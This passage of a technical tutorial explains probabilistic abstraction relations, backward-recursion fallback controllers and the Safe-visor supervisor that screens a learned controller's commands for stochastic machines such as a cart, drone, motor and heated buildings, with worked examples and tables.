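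The cancellation also depends on the noise being additive. If the noise's effect grew with position, as in x′ = x + u + xw, the gap would contain the term (x − x̂)w. A large enough w could then make the gap exceed any bound, so δ would have to be positive.

Interval models can reach a δ of zero in another way. In Nazeri and colleagues' abstraction, some choice of probabilities within the model's ranges fits the concrete system, so a coupling can keep the states matched with probability 1. They use this coupling to prove the abstraction correct.

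The fallback calculation of Zhong and colleagues needs a slightly stronger version of the second condition. The probability of staying matched must be at least 1 − δ for each possible next abstract state, not only on average over them. They note that the existing ways of constructing a relation already ensure this.

### Trading distance for probability

A designer may prefer an abstraction without noise, because planning on it is easier. The gap then contains the real cart's noise:

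e′ = 0.5e + w − r

If the gap is at most ε now, it will still be at most ε after the next step as long as the noise is no larger than 0.5ε − 0.05. δ is the probability that the noise is larger than that. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the trade-off is as follows:

| ε | Noise the relation can absorb | δ at most | Wall for the abstract cart | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.075 |
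| 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.00018 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Adding 0.05 to ε twice reduces δ first by a factor of about 17 and then by a factor of about 70, because the tails of the bell curve thin out quickly. Since the risk δ applies again at every step, a δ of 0.21 would be useless for all but the shortest runs. An ε of 0.20 also leaves the abstract cart as much room here as 0.15 does, because the cart's positions are multiples of 0.1 and it has to stop at 0.8 in both cases.

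The values of δ are about twice as large as necessary because they include large noise in both directions. When the gap is at its limit, only noise that widens it can break the match.

ε cannot go below 0.1, however large a δ the designer accepts, because the rounding error remains even when the noise is zero. Haesaert and colleagues found a similar lower limit in their examples, and that limit depended on how large the abstract commands could be.

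They also showed that when a designer simplifies in two stages, with bounds ε₁ and δ₁ for the first and ε₂ and δ₂ for the second, the combined bounds are ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. The designer can therefore justify each stage separately, for example first dropping some state variables and then dividing the rest into cells. For several machines side by side, *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* takes the largest of their ε values and combines the δ values as 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δₙ). Ten machines with a δ of 0.001 each have a joint δ of just under 0.01. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) develops similar relations for networks of connected systems.

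Sometimes another coupling works better than identical noise. The coupling compensator of van Huijgevoort and Haesaert shifts the abstract system's noise in proportion to the gap, so that the noise pushes the abstract state towards the real one. This uses none of the motor's range. But each noise must keep its own bell curve, and two bell curves with different centres overlap only partly, so the shift adds to δ. For the cart with shared noise, a shift of up to 0.001 would reduce ε only from 0.100 to 0.098 while raising δ from 0 to 0.02. This is a poor trade-off, but it improves when the noise is large compared with the gap.

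### The recipe for linear models

Most machines have several state variables, and errors in them interact. A small position lead over the simplified machine matters less if the real machine is also moving more slowly. The relation for a linear model therefore usually has the shape of an ellipsoid, which can allow a larger error in one direction than in another.

Let the concrete and reduced models be

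x′ = Ax + Bu + Fw, y = Cx

x̂′ = Âx̂ + B̂û + F̂w + r, ŷ = Ĉx̂

where r is again the rounding error. A matrix P expands the reduced state to full size, so the gap is e = x − Px̂. The relation consists of all pairs with eᵀMe ≤ ε², where the matrix M sets the shape of the ellipsoid. The interface is

u = Lû + Qx̂ + K(x − Px̂)

The first term passes on the abstract command. The second makes up for differences between how the two models move on their own, and the third is the feedback correction, with the gain K in the role of the cart's −0.5. If the designer chooses the matrices so that Ĉ = CP and AP + BQ = PÂ, the gap changes as follows:

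e′ = (A + BK)e + (BL − PB̂)û + (F − PF̂)w − Pr

The feedback acts on the old gap through A + BK. The other terms are disturbances caused by mismatched commands, mismatched noise and rounding. Let g be the sum of their largest sizes, measured with M, where the noise counts only up to a level that it exceeds with probability δ. It is then enough to check three inequalities:

M ⪰ CᵀC

(A + BK)ᵀM(A + BK) ⪯ κM

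√κ ε + g ≤ ε

The matrix inequality M ⪰ CᵀC means that eᵀMe is at least the squared output gap for every e, so matched states have outputs within ε of each other. The second inequality ensures that feedback shrinks the gap to at most √κ times its old size. The third ensures that the shrunken gap plus the new disturbances is still at most ε. For the cart with shared noise, M is 1, √κ is 0.5 and g is 0.05, which gives the ε of 0.1 found above.

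Zhong and colleagues turned this into a search. They choose δ and then try many combinations of ε and κ. For each combination, they look for M and K together by solving a semidefinite program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem. If this succeeds, they compute g and check the last inequality. Anyone can check M and K by substituting them into the inequalities, so the proof doesn't depend on how the solver found them.

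The search must also keep the total command within the motor's limits. Zhong and colleagues first fix the range of abstract commands, then require that the correction fit into what remains, for every gap in the ellipsoid. In their two-car example, the follower's command can reach 8 in either direction. The correction can use up to about 5.2 of that and the term Qx̂ about 1.9, while passing on the abstract command uses less than 0.1.

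In this example, δ is positive even though both models share the same noise. Most of the noise acts on the leader's speed, which the reduced model has no variable for. The noise therefore cannot cancel completely, whatever F̂ the designer chooses.

### Nonlinear models

The three conditions also apply to nonlinear systems, but there is no general method for finding the relation and the interface. Contracting systems are one case where they can be found. Suppose that applying the same command to any two states multiplies the distance between them by at most ℓ < 1, and that the noises of the two models never differ by more than c. Haesaert and colleagues show that the distance between the two models' states then stays within c/(1 − ℓ) if it starts there, with δ = 0.

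The method of Zhong and colleagues covers linear models with one added nonlinear term φ, as long as the slope of φ stays between two known limits. They give magnetic bearings and robots with fixed joints as applications. The interface may adjust its gain to the current slope. The solver checks the matrix inequalities at both slope limits and at zero, which is sufficient for all the slopes in between.

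The paper's example has three state variables, a sine term and an opponent. The paper reduces it to one variable and finds a relation with ε = 0.1509 and δ = 0.001. The output had to stay between −2 and 2, or between −1.8 and 1.8 for some starting states, so tightening these limits by ε removes less than a tenth of the band on each side.

For other nonlinear models, a designer can approximate the dynamics with linear pieces, as SySCoRe 2.0 does, but each piece adds its own approximation error to the gap between the real and abstract outputs.

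### Bounding the gap over a whole run

An approximate probabilistic relation limits the risk at each step. A stochastic simulation function instead gives a direct bound on the largest gap during the whole run. Lavaei, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues (2017), in *Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems*, define it as a function V of the two states that is large whenever the outputs are far apart and that tends to shrink. In a common version, V is at least the squared output gap, and some concrete command always ensures that

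expected next V ≤ (1 − λ)V + ψ

Here λ is the share of V that disappears at each step, and ψ is what noise and mismatched commands add. If V starts at zero and ε² is at least ψ/λ, then

P(the gap reaches ε within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − ψ/ε²)ᵀ

where the exponent T is the number of steps. Lavaei and colleagues used this to reduce four connected subsystems with 25 variables each to one variable each. With ψ = 0.01, the gap stays below 1 for ten steps with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Reducing 100 variables to 4 is impressive, but every variable in this example has its own actuator, which few real machines have.

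The main advantage of this approach is that the two models can have independent noise. Lavaei and colleagues call shared noise a strong assumption, because the abstraction then needs access to the concrete system's noise. In their setting, leaving noise out of the abstraction is best, since independent noise can only widen the gap between the two outputs.

The bound is looser when the noise is Gaussian, because the inequality uses only the average of V and not the noise's thin tails. For the cart with a noiseless abstraction and an ε of 0.25, taking V as the squared gap gives a bound of about 47 per cent on the risk over ten steps, while the relation gives about 0.2 per cent with the same interface.

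Simulation functions also need stability, because V has to shrink on average. The definition of the approximate probabilistic relation does not require it, but the recipe for linear systems does need feedback that shrinks the gap between the real and abstract systems. The two methods therefore differ less in practice than in their definitions.

### Two heated buildings

Haesaert and colleagues tested their relation on two models of heated buildings. The first building has two rooms, and its state consists of their temperatures and the outside temperature. The abstraction keeps only the two room temperatures and has no noise. At every step, the interface removes the whole predicted difference between the models, including the effect of the weather, so only the new noise remains. They chose an ε of 0.16 °C, which gives a δ of 0.073. Both rooms had to reach the range from 20.5 to 21 °C and stay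 there. This ε narrows the target range from 0.5 to 0.18 degrees.

In a simulation of 200 steps, the gap exceeded ε four times, while a δ of 0.073 allows for about fifteen. The value 0.073 comes from treating the noise as equally strong in all directions, though it is more than twice as strong in one direction as in another. A direct calculation gives a probability of about 0.025 per step, or about five times in 200 steps.

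After each of these events, the controller reset the abstract state and carried on. The formal bound does not cover these resets. With a δ of 0.073, the bound gives practically no assurance that the states stay matched for all 200 steps, so the only evidence for the longer run is the simulation.

The second building is an office, modelled with five state variables. Its air temperature had to stay within half a degree of the target for 30 minutes, or six steps, despite disturbances from people, sunshine and errors in the weather forecast. Forecast errors persist from one step to the next, which would violate the assumption of independent noise. Haesaert and colleagues therefore made the error the fifth state variable, driven by independent noise. A designer could model a long gust of wind in the same way.

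The reduced model had two variables, with an ε of about 0.2 and a δ of about 0.01. To guarantee that the full model stayed within half a degree of the target, the abstract temperature had to stay within 0.2986 degrees of it. A grid of 26 million points gave a probability of 0.8412 that it would. Subtracting 0.0983 for the grid's error and 0.0585 for the accumulated δ leaves a guaranteed probability of 0.6844 for the full model. In 100,000 simulated runs, however, the full model stayed within half a degree 99.9 per cent of the time.

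About half of the shortfall comes from ε, because the reduced model often leaves the narrower band while the air temperature is still well within the permitted band. The actual gap between the two models' outputs was probably much smaller than 0.2 most of the time. In the simulations, the full model stayed inside the narrower band 86.05 per cent of the time and the reduced model 85.81 per cent. The proof has to allow for the worst matched pair at every step, even though such pairs are rare.

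### When the search fails

If the solver finds no M and K for a linear model at any combination of ε and κ, the likely cause is the limited command range. Zhong and colleagues prove that, without command limits, suitable matrices exist exactly when the system is stabilisable, meaning that some feedback can keep its motion from growing. If a stabilisable system has no solution, the designer can restrict the abstract commands to leave more range for the correction. Raising ε may make a solution harder to find, because the interface must then be able to correct larger gaps.

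If the solver finds M and K but the last inequality fails, g is too large. The designer should work out which disturbance contributes most to it:

| Disturbance | What to change |
|---|---|
| Rounding of states | Use smaller cells |
| Mismatched commands | Use smaller abstract commands, or choose a better L |
| Mismatched noise | Accept a larger δ, adjust F̂, or keep more state variables |
| Rounding of the opponent's moves | Divide the opponent's range more finely |
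| Effects of the opponent that the reduced model cannot represent | Keep the state variables that the opponent acts on |

The search can also succeed with an ε that is too large for the requirement. Keeping more state variables may help, but reducing the model differently can work better. In the office example, Haesaert and colleagues reduced the model both directly and after adding feedback to suppress the motions the heater can control. The second method keeps the motions the heater can't correct, which the reduced model most needs to reproduce. For all but the largest δ they list, a one-variable model built the second way had a smaller ε than a two-variable model built directly.

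## Computing the fallback controller and the probability it guarantees

Once the relation is proved, the designer can compute the fallback on the abstraction and transfer its guarantee to the concrete system. The computation works backwards from the end of the horizon. With no steps left, a run has either broken the requirement or it hasn't. With one step left, the designer finds the command least likely to break it. The designer then uses the risk that remains under that command in the calculation for two steps left, and so on back to the start.

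### The backward recursion

Take a requirement that a finite run can break, so that an accepting automaton state means a violation. Let Vₙ(x̂, q) be an upper bound on the probability of a violation within the next n steps, given the abstract state x̂ and the automaton state q. Zhong and colleagues set V₀ to 1 if q is accepting and to 0 otherwise. Each further step back follows from

Vₙ₊₁(x̂, q) = min over û of [(1 − δ) Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û) Vₙ(x̂′, q̄) + δ]

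where T̂ is the transition matrix and the sum runs over all next abstract states x̂′. If q is already accepting, the value stays at 1. The command û that achieves the minimum goes into the fallback's table as the entry for (x̂, q) with n + 1 steps left.

This computation is the textbook method for a finite Markov decision process, with two corrections, δ and q̄, that make the result valid for the concrete system as well.

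The δ terms account for the chance that the two systems stop matching. With probability at most δ, the next pair of states is no longer matched, and the recursion counts this as a certain violation. Otherwise the risk is the value of Vₙ at the next state. This calculation requires the stronger version of the relation's second condition, which limits the probability of losing the match to δ for each next abstract state separately. If the limit held only on average, the losses could all occur at harmless next states, where counting them as violations raises the bound most. The designer would then have to add δ to the full expected risk instead of to 1 − δ times that risk.

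The other correction, q̄, is needed because the automaton reads the real output, while the recursion has only the abstract one. The real output can be anywhere within ε of the abstract output, and that range may contain more than one label. Of all the automaton states that outputs in this range could lead to, the recursion uses the one with the highest Vₙ. In the motor example, ε is 0.1138 and the inner band starts at about 5.89 radians per second. If the abstract speed is 5.85, the real speed may or may not be in the band, so the recursion uses the riskier case. The wrapper reads the real speed during operation, so the correction makes only the calculated bound more conservative.

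### Three steps of the cart by hand

The cart from the previous section has a wall at 1, and its position stays within 0.1 of the abstract cart's. An abstract position of 1.0 must count as a violation, because the real cart could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. Suppose the abstract command can be −0.1, 0 or 0.1. After rounding, the noise leaves the abstract cart at its commanded position with probability 0.6, moves it 0.1 to either side with probability 0.19 each, and moves it 0.2 to either side with probability 0.01 each. The cart's δ was 0 with shared noise, but this example uses 0.001 to show the effect of the correction.

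At 0.9 with one step left, standing still leads to a violation with probability 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20. If the controller backs away by 0.1, only the jump of 0.2 causes a violation, and its probability is 0.01. The fallback therefore backs away, and the bound is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.01099.

With two steps left at 0.9, the cart backs away again. It hits the wall with probability 0.01, ends up back at 0.9 with probability 0.19, and lands at 0.8 or lower with probability 0.80. Using the one-step values for those positions, the expected risk is

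0.01 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.01099 + 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.01289

and the bound is 0.999 × 0.01289 + 0.001 = 0.01388. Repeating this for the other positions gives the table below, with a last column that shows the result for a δ of 0.

| Abstract position | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 3 steps left, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10% | 1.39% | 1.53% | 1.23% |
| 0.8 | 0.10% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.01% |
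| 0.7 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.0001% |

Most of the bound at 0.9 comes from a real chance of hitting the wall, while nearly all of it at 0.8 and 0.7 comes from δ. The margin of ε also raises the bound. If an abstract position of 1.0 were acceptable, the bound at 0.9 with one step left would be 0.10 per cent instead of 1.10 per cent.

### Opponents, and requirements to fulfil

If the model includes an opponent, the recursion also takes a maximum over the opponent's moves ŵ:

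Vₙ₊₁(x̂, q) = min over û, max over ŵ, of [(1 − δ) Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û, ŵ) Vₙ(x̂′, q̄) + δ]

For each command, the designer finds the opponent's most damaging reply, and picks the command whose worst reply does the least damage. Suppose the opponent can push the cart up to 0.1 towards the wall at each step. When the cart is at 0.9, the push cancels its retreat, and the bound with one step left rises from 1.1 to 20 per cent. Zhong and colleagues' theorem covers every opponent strategy, including those that depend on the whole history of the run.

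For a requirement that a finite run can fulfil, acceptance means success, and the recursion computes a lower bound on its probability:

Vₙ₊₁(x̂, q) = max over û of [(1 − δ) Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û) Vₙ(x̂′, q̲)]

Here q̲ is the possible automaton state with the lowest Vₙ. If there is an opponent, the formula also takes a minimum over the opponent's moves. There is no δ term after the sum, because a run that has lost the match counts as a failure and so adds nothing to the probability of success. The bound on the probability of failure is 1 minus the result.

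### How δ adds up

The recursion applies δ again at every step. If each step has the same risk p on the abstraction, the bound after n steps is

1 − [(1 − δ)(1 − p)]ⁿ

With a p of 0.0001, the risk over the drone's 600 steps is about 6 per cent. A δ of 0.001 raises the bound on that risk to about 48 per cent, although the drone itself is no more dangerous. With a δ of 0.01, the factor (1 − δ)⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.0024, so the bound is useless because it exceeds 99.7 per cent even for a drone that never fails.

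The next table shows the bound that δ alone produces over the horizons of three Safe-visor examples.

| δ | 8 steps (two cars) | 600 steps (drone) | 21,000 steps (motor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.008% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00008% | 0.006% | 0.2% |

For the drone's η of 0.01, δ would have to be below about 0.000017, and a δ at that limit would leave no room for the real risk. The drone and motor designs avoid this problem because their abstractions keep all the state variables and share the noise, which makes δ exactly 0. Dropping state variables usually makes δ positive, so it suits short horizons better than long ones. Halving the time step also makes the problem worse, because a fixed δ then applies twice as many times per minute.

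A requirement to reach a target tolerates a larger δ than a requirement to stay inside a region, because δ no longer applies once the automaton has accepted. Suppose a machine has a 30 per cent chance of reaching its target at each step and δ is 0.1. As the horizon grows, the guaranteed probability of success approaches 0.27/0.37, or 73 per cent. The same δ would reduce a guarantee of staying inside a region for 90 steps to less than 0.01 per cent. This explains how *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) can handle reaching requirements with no time limit. The paper proves that repeating a recursion with corrections for ε and δ converges to a lower bound on the probability of success.

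### Reading the horizon

If a guarantee of 99 per cent for one minute applies again at the start of every minute, the guaranteed probability of an hour without a violation is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. Over eight hours, it is below 1 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent for an hour, the designer would need about 99.983 per cent for each minute.

Even the 55 per cent holds only if each minute starts from a state in which the guarantee is available, which the recursion does not ensure. Since V₀ is 0 for every state that has not yet broken the requirement, a drone 49 centimetres from the vehicle and moving outwards at the end of the minute counts as a full success. The recursion therefore does not penalise the fallback for reaching such a state in its last steps, even though it is among the worst states in which to start the next minute.

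One remedy is to set V₀ to 1 in every state that would be a bad start for the next minute. Another is to run the recursion over the full hour. Storage is rarely an obstacle to such a long horizon, because the table grows in proportion to the number of steps while the transition matrix stays the same size. In an early drone study by Zhong and colleagues, with 20 steps per second, the matrix took 7.1 GB and the table for one minute took 31 MB, so a table for an hour would take about 1.9 GB.

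### The smallest η the wrapper can promise

The last round of the recursion gives v = V_H(x̂₀, q̄₀), the bound for the starting state when the fallback controls the system for the whole horizon. Zhong and colleagues state that the wrapper can guarantee any η ≥ v. No filter built on this calculation can guarantee less than v, even by rejecting every command the network proposes, because v is already the minimum over all commands the fallback could choose.

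η should be well above v, because the supervisor can use only the difference between them to let the network's commands through. In the early drone study, v was 0.74 per cent for the task of staying within 0.7 metres of the vehicle for a minute, so an η of 0.5 per cent would have been impossible, and 1 per cent would have left only about a quarter of a percentage point for the network.

Whether the condition holds also depends on where the run starts. For the cart with three steps left and an η of 1 per cent, a start at 0.8 is acceptable because v is 0.31 per cent, but a start at 0.9 is not, because v is 1.53 per cent. A guarantee should therefore come with the set of starting states for which it holds.

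### When v is too large

Repeating the recursion with δ set to 0 before changing the design shows how much of the risk comes from δ, although the result is no longer a guarantee. For the cart at 0.8, v falls from 0.31 to 0.01 per cent, so almost all of the risk comes from δ. At 0.9, v falls only from 1.53 to 1.23 per cent, so a smaller δ would not help much. Setting ε to 0 tests the effect of the distance in the same way. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* adds an optimistic recursion that gives an upper bound on the probability of success. If this upper bound is too low, the requirement has to change.

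A finer grid reduces ε. For the motor, Zhong and colleagues found that each refinement also lowered the bound on the violation probability. But halving the cell width in two dimensions takes 16 times as much memory.

A smaller δ usually requires a larger ε, but over long horizons the trade can be well worth making. With the noiseless abstraction of the cart, an ε of 0.25 gave a δ of 0.00018, which adds up to about 10 per cent over 600 steps. Raising ε to 0.28 reduces δ to roughly 0.00001 and the total to about 0.6 per cent. The abstract cart has to stop at 0.7 in both cases, so the only drawback is slightly larger corrections.

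Shortening the horizon lowers v without any new computation, because the recursion has already produced the values for every shorter horizon. But the guarantee also ends sooner, so the designer needs a plan for when it does, such as landing the drone.

Weakening the requirement can help more than the change in the limit suggests, because ε takes a fixed amount off each side. In the early drone study, ε was 0.29 metres, so a limit of 0.7 metres left the abstract drone 0.41 metres on each side. A limit of 0.5 metres would have left 0.21 metres, about half as much. Whoever wrote the requirement would have to decide whether people near the drone can accept the wider limit, since the recursion doesn't determine that.

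### From the table to real commands

The recursion produces a table of abstract commands. To turn these into commands for the machine, the wrapper repeats the following steps at each time k:

1. Read the real state x.
2. Update the abstract state x̂ from the new real state, the previous pair of states, the previous abstract command and, if there is one, the opponent's last move.
3. Update the automaton state q from the label of the real output.
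4. Look up the abstract command û for (x̂, q) with H − k steps left.
5. Send the machine the command u = ν(x, x̂, û), where ν is the interface function.

Suppose the abstract cart is at 0.90 and the real one is at 0.95. The table gives −0.1, and the interface's correction makes the real command −0.125. If the noise is 0.02, the real cart moves to 0.845 and the abstract one to 0.82, which rounds to 0.8. The next lookup uses this rounded abstract position instead of the real one.

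In step 2, the wrapper uses the opponent's last move, so it must be able to determine that move in practice. This requirement can be easy to miss in the theory. For the drone, the wrapper must find out how hard the vehicle accelerated during the previous step, because otherwise it can't distinguish that acceleration from noise. It needs this figure only after the step has ended.

The interface needs part of the command range for its corrections, so the recursion can use only the rest. In the early drone study, this limited the fallback to 0.12 out of a range of 0.25. The designer has to choose the limit before running the recursion, and a poor choice can raise v even with a fine grid.

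All the heavy computation happens before the machine starts, and in simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the finished controllers took less than 0.08 milliseconds per step on average. *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* (2022) extends the approach to concrete models with uncertain parameters. It proves that a valid translation into real commands exists if one abstraction is related to the model in the required way.

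### How conservative the bounds are

Zhong and colleagues compared the proved probabilities of success with 100,000 simulated runs for each of three drone requirements:

| Requirement | Steps | Proved | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 0.7 m of the vehicle | 1,200 | at least 99.26% | 100% |
| Get from 0.6 m to within 0.5 m | 100 | at least 94.77% | 100% |
| Reach the 0.45 m band and hold it briefly | 40 | at least 98.75% | 100% |

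The gaps are much smaller than in Haesaert and colleagues' office building example, where the proved probability was 68 per cent and the simulated one was 99.9 per cent. Part of each gap would remain even if the proved bound were tight, because the simulated vehicle chose its accelerations at random, while the proof allows for the worst acceleration at every step. Nobody has measured how the drone would perform against a vehicle that always chooses the worst acceleration, because that strategy is hard to compute for the full model.

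The same study reports a fourth figure that is inconsistent with its own recursion. For the example with three state variables and a sine term, it gives a guarantee of 99.90 per cent over 20 steps with a δ of 0.001. Twenty rounds with that δ give a violation bound of at least 1.98 per cent, so the guarantee cannot exceed 98.02 per cent. Either the calculation used a smaller δ or the figure is wrong. Readers can check a published guarantee this way by comparing the stated probability with (1 − δ)ᴴ, provided the requirement is one that a run can violate.

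Older methods were far more conservative. They computed the probability on the grid and then allowed for an error e in either direction, which grew with the cell width and, in these examples, roughly with the number of steps. For the three drone requirements and the same cells, Zhong and colleagues calculated values of e of about 36,000, 4,400 and 1,300. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so these bounds give no information. A reasonable e for the one-minute requirement would need cells about half a micrometre wide and about 10¹⁹ GB of memory. Even so, the controllers that the older method produced for the first two requirements also succeeded in every simulated run. The improvement comes from treating rounding as a distance that feedback keeps correcting instead of as an error in probability that accumulates.

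The bound also depends on the recursion, even with the same relation. For systems without an opponent, Zhong and colleagues prove that their bound is never worse than the one from *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*. The advantage comes from the stronger condition on δ, which lets them include every abstract state in the sum.

Interval models do not require δ, and each step adds pessimism only to the extent that their ranges of transition probabilities are wide. For their factored models, Mathiesen and colleagues find the worst case one axis at a time, because optimising over all axes together is not a linear problem. This gives a slightly pessimistic but valid bound, which they prove is at least as tight as the bound from multiplying the ranges into an ordinary interval model. Multiplying them allows combinations that no set of independent axes could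 produce.

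## Checking the learned controller's commands at run time

The fallback's table and its risk bound v are ready before the machine starts. During the run, the supervisor must check at every step whether the network's command can replace the fallback's without raising the total risk above η.

### One pass through the loop

In the 2021 Safe-visor design, Zhong and colleagues run the following loop at every time step:

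1. Measure the real state x and update the abstract state x̂ and the automaton state q, exactly as when the fallback works alone.
2. Receive the network's command, and look up the fallback's command for (x̂, q).
3. Test whether the real and abstract systems would stay matched under the network's command.
4. If they would, estimate the probability of a violation over the whole horizon.
5. Send the machine the network's command if it passes both tests, and the fallback's command otherwise.
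6. Record the abstract command that belongs to the command sent.

At the start there is no abstract state to update, so the designer picks one that matches the real state. In the motor study described below, the real motor starts at a speed of 6.283 radians per second and a current of 1.256. The abstract motor starts at the centre of a nearby cell, at 6.3225 and 1.23. The gap between them is about 0.05, within the study's ε of 0.1138.

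Step 6 is easy to overlook. The fallback produces an abstract command, which the interface function translates into a real one. But when the network is in charge, the supervisor starts with a real command and must find a matching abstract command. If it recorded the fallback's abstract command instead, the abstract system would follow the fallback while the real one followed the network, and the two would soon diverge.

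### The matching test

The supervisor searches for an abstract command û that would keep the pair of states matched with probability at least 1 − δ. If none exists, it rejects the network's command without estimating any risk.

For the cart on a line, both systems receive the same noise, so the noise cancels. If the network commands u and the gap is e = x − x̂, the next gap is

e′ = e + u − û − r

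where the rounding error r is at most 0.05 in either direction. With an ε of 0.1, the cart stays matched for certain if e + u − û is between −0.05 and 0.05.

Suppose the abstract cart is at 0.50 and the real one is at 0.58, so e is 0.08. The abstract commands run from −0.3 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. If the network commands u = 0.2, then e + u is 0.28. The closest abstract command is 0.3, which leaves a difference of 0.02, so the supervisor accepts the network's command. If the network commands 0.3, then e + u is 0.38. The closest abstract command is still 0.3, which leaves a difference of 0.08. Rounding could widen that to 0.13, so the supervisor rejects the network's command.

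The test rejects the command of 0.3 because the real cart is already ahead of the abstract one, and the command would take it further ahead than the abstract cart can follow. If the real cart were 0.08 behind instead, the same command would pass. The test uses only the gap between the two carts, so the distance to the wall doesn't affect the result.

The spacing of the abstract commands also affects which real commands pass the test. Here they are 0.1 apart, twice the tolerance of 0.05, so every real command between the extremes is within tolerance of one of them. If they were 0.2 apart, half of the commands in that range would fail.

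For a linear model, Zhong and colleagues check the inequality

‖φ − PB̂û‖ ≤ ε − γ, with φ = Ax + Bu − PÂx̂

where ‖v‖ is the square root of vᵀMv, the distance that defines the relation. The vector φ is the gap that the network's command would produce if the abstract command were zero. The allowance γ covers rounding, any noise that doesn't cancel and, if there is an opponent, the difference between its real move and the abstract one. For the cart, φ is e + u and γ is 0.05. The designer computes γ in advance, so the supervisor only has to compute φ and try a short list of abstract commands.

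### The risk test

Calculating the exact probability of a violation requires the network's command in every state the machine might reach, including states that this run never visited. The supervisor has access only to the path the machine has taken. In 2019, Zhong and colleagues therefore proposed a history-based supervisor, which combines the risks along that path with the assumption that the fallback takes over after the present command.

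For a requirement that a finite run can break, Zhong (2023), in *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes the estimate as

estimated risk = 1 − C₁ × C₂

C₁ is a lower bound on the probability of having stayed safe and matched so far. It is a product with one factor for each step already taken:

C₁(k) = ∏ (1 − δ) Σ T̂(x̂ | x̂(z − 1), û(z − 1)), for z from 1 to k

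The sum runs over the abstract states that are certainly safe, meaning that no real output within ε of them would break the requirement. C₂ is the corresponding bound for the rest of the run, if the machine executes the present command and then follows the fallback:

C₂(k) = (1 − δ)(1 − Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û) V_{H−k−1}(x̂′, q̄))

Here V is the table of risks from the backward recursion. If there is an opponent, both formulas assume its worst move. The supervisor accepts the command if the estimated risk is at most η.

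The calculation doesn't slow down as the run gets longer, because each step only multiplies C₁ by one more factor. The work per step grows with the number of abstract states, the number of opponent moves and the number of abstract commands that passed the matching test.

If several abstract commands passed, the supervisor uses the riskiest one, both in the estimate and in step 6 of the loop. This is stricter than necessary, because any of them would keep the pair matched. The supervisor could use the least risky one instead, as long as it also recorded that one.

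### Spending the risk budget

The difference between η and v is how much more risk the supervisor can allow. Risky commands reduce it, and the supervisor doesn't add back the risk of an immediate violation when that violation doesn't happen.

In this example, the cart is near its wall, the noise is the same as in the earlier risk table, and δ is 0. An abstract position of 1.0 counts as a violation. The run has three steps, η is 2 per cent, and the network commands the cart to stand still at every step.

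| Step | Abstract position | C₁ | C₂ | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9877 | 1.23% | Accept |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.9881 | 2.18% | Reject and back away |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.00% | Accept |

At step 0, standing still has a 1 per cent chance of an immediate violation and adds about 0.23 per cent of later risk. The supervisor accepts the command, and the cart happens to stay at 0.8. At step 1 the network outputs the same command. Taken alone, it would now have a risk of 1.19 per cent and would pass, but C₁ has fallen to 0.99, so the total exceeds 2 per cent and the fallback takes over. At step 2 the cart is far enough from the wall that standing still carries no risk, so the network is back in control.

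C₁ stays at 0.99 even though this cart never hit the wall, because η limits the share of all runs that end in a violation. Of 100 carts that stand still at step 0, about one hits the wall, and the safe runs of the other 99 don't reduce that share.

C₁ never rises, so if it drops below 1 − η, no command can pass for the rest of the run, even a harmless one. The rule also doesn't reserve any of the risk budget for later steps, so a network that takes risks early can use it up. Over a long horizon, the budget per step is tiny. With an η of 0.001 and 21,000 steps, an average risk of 5 in 100 million per step uses the whole budget.

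In two 2019 experiments by Zhong and colleagues, a supervisor kept the violation rate below the tolerated risk, but close to it. In the first, a room had to stay between 19 and 21 °C for 40 steps, with a tolerated risk of 1 per cent, and the controller being supervised never switched the heater on. The temperature left this range in 0.82 per cent of a million simulated runs with the fallback alone, and in 0.98 per cent with the supervised controller. In the second, the controller switched a traffic light between red and green at every step, regardless of traffic, for more than 8,000 steps. The tolerated risk was 0.05 per cent, and the violation rates were 0.011 per cent with the fallback alone and 0.042 per cent with the supervised controller.

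### Does the bound hold for any network?

Zhong and colleagues state a theorem that the wrapped system violates the requirement with probability at most η, whatever the network does. They treat the network, the supervisor and the fallback as one controller. Every command that reaches the machine has an abstract counterpart, because the interface supplies one for the fallback's commands and the matching test finds one for the network's. The combined controller is therefore a controller for the abstraction, and the backward recursion gives a valid bound on its risk.

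The proof then expands this recursion step by step and replaces each average over possible states with the worst case. The risk is therefore at most the largest value of 1 − C₁ × C₂ on any possible history. If the supervisor keeps 1 − C₁ × C₂ at or below η on every history, the theorem follows. The argument does not depend on how the network chooses its commands.

The phrase "on every history" is the weak point, because the supervisor enforces the limit only when it accepts a command. If noise then takes the machine to a bad state, the estimate can exceed η even with the fallback in control, and rejecting the network's next command doesn't bring it back below η.

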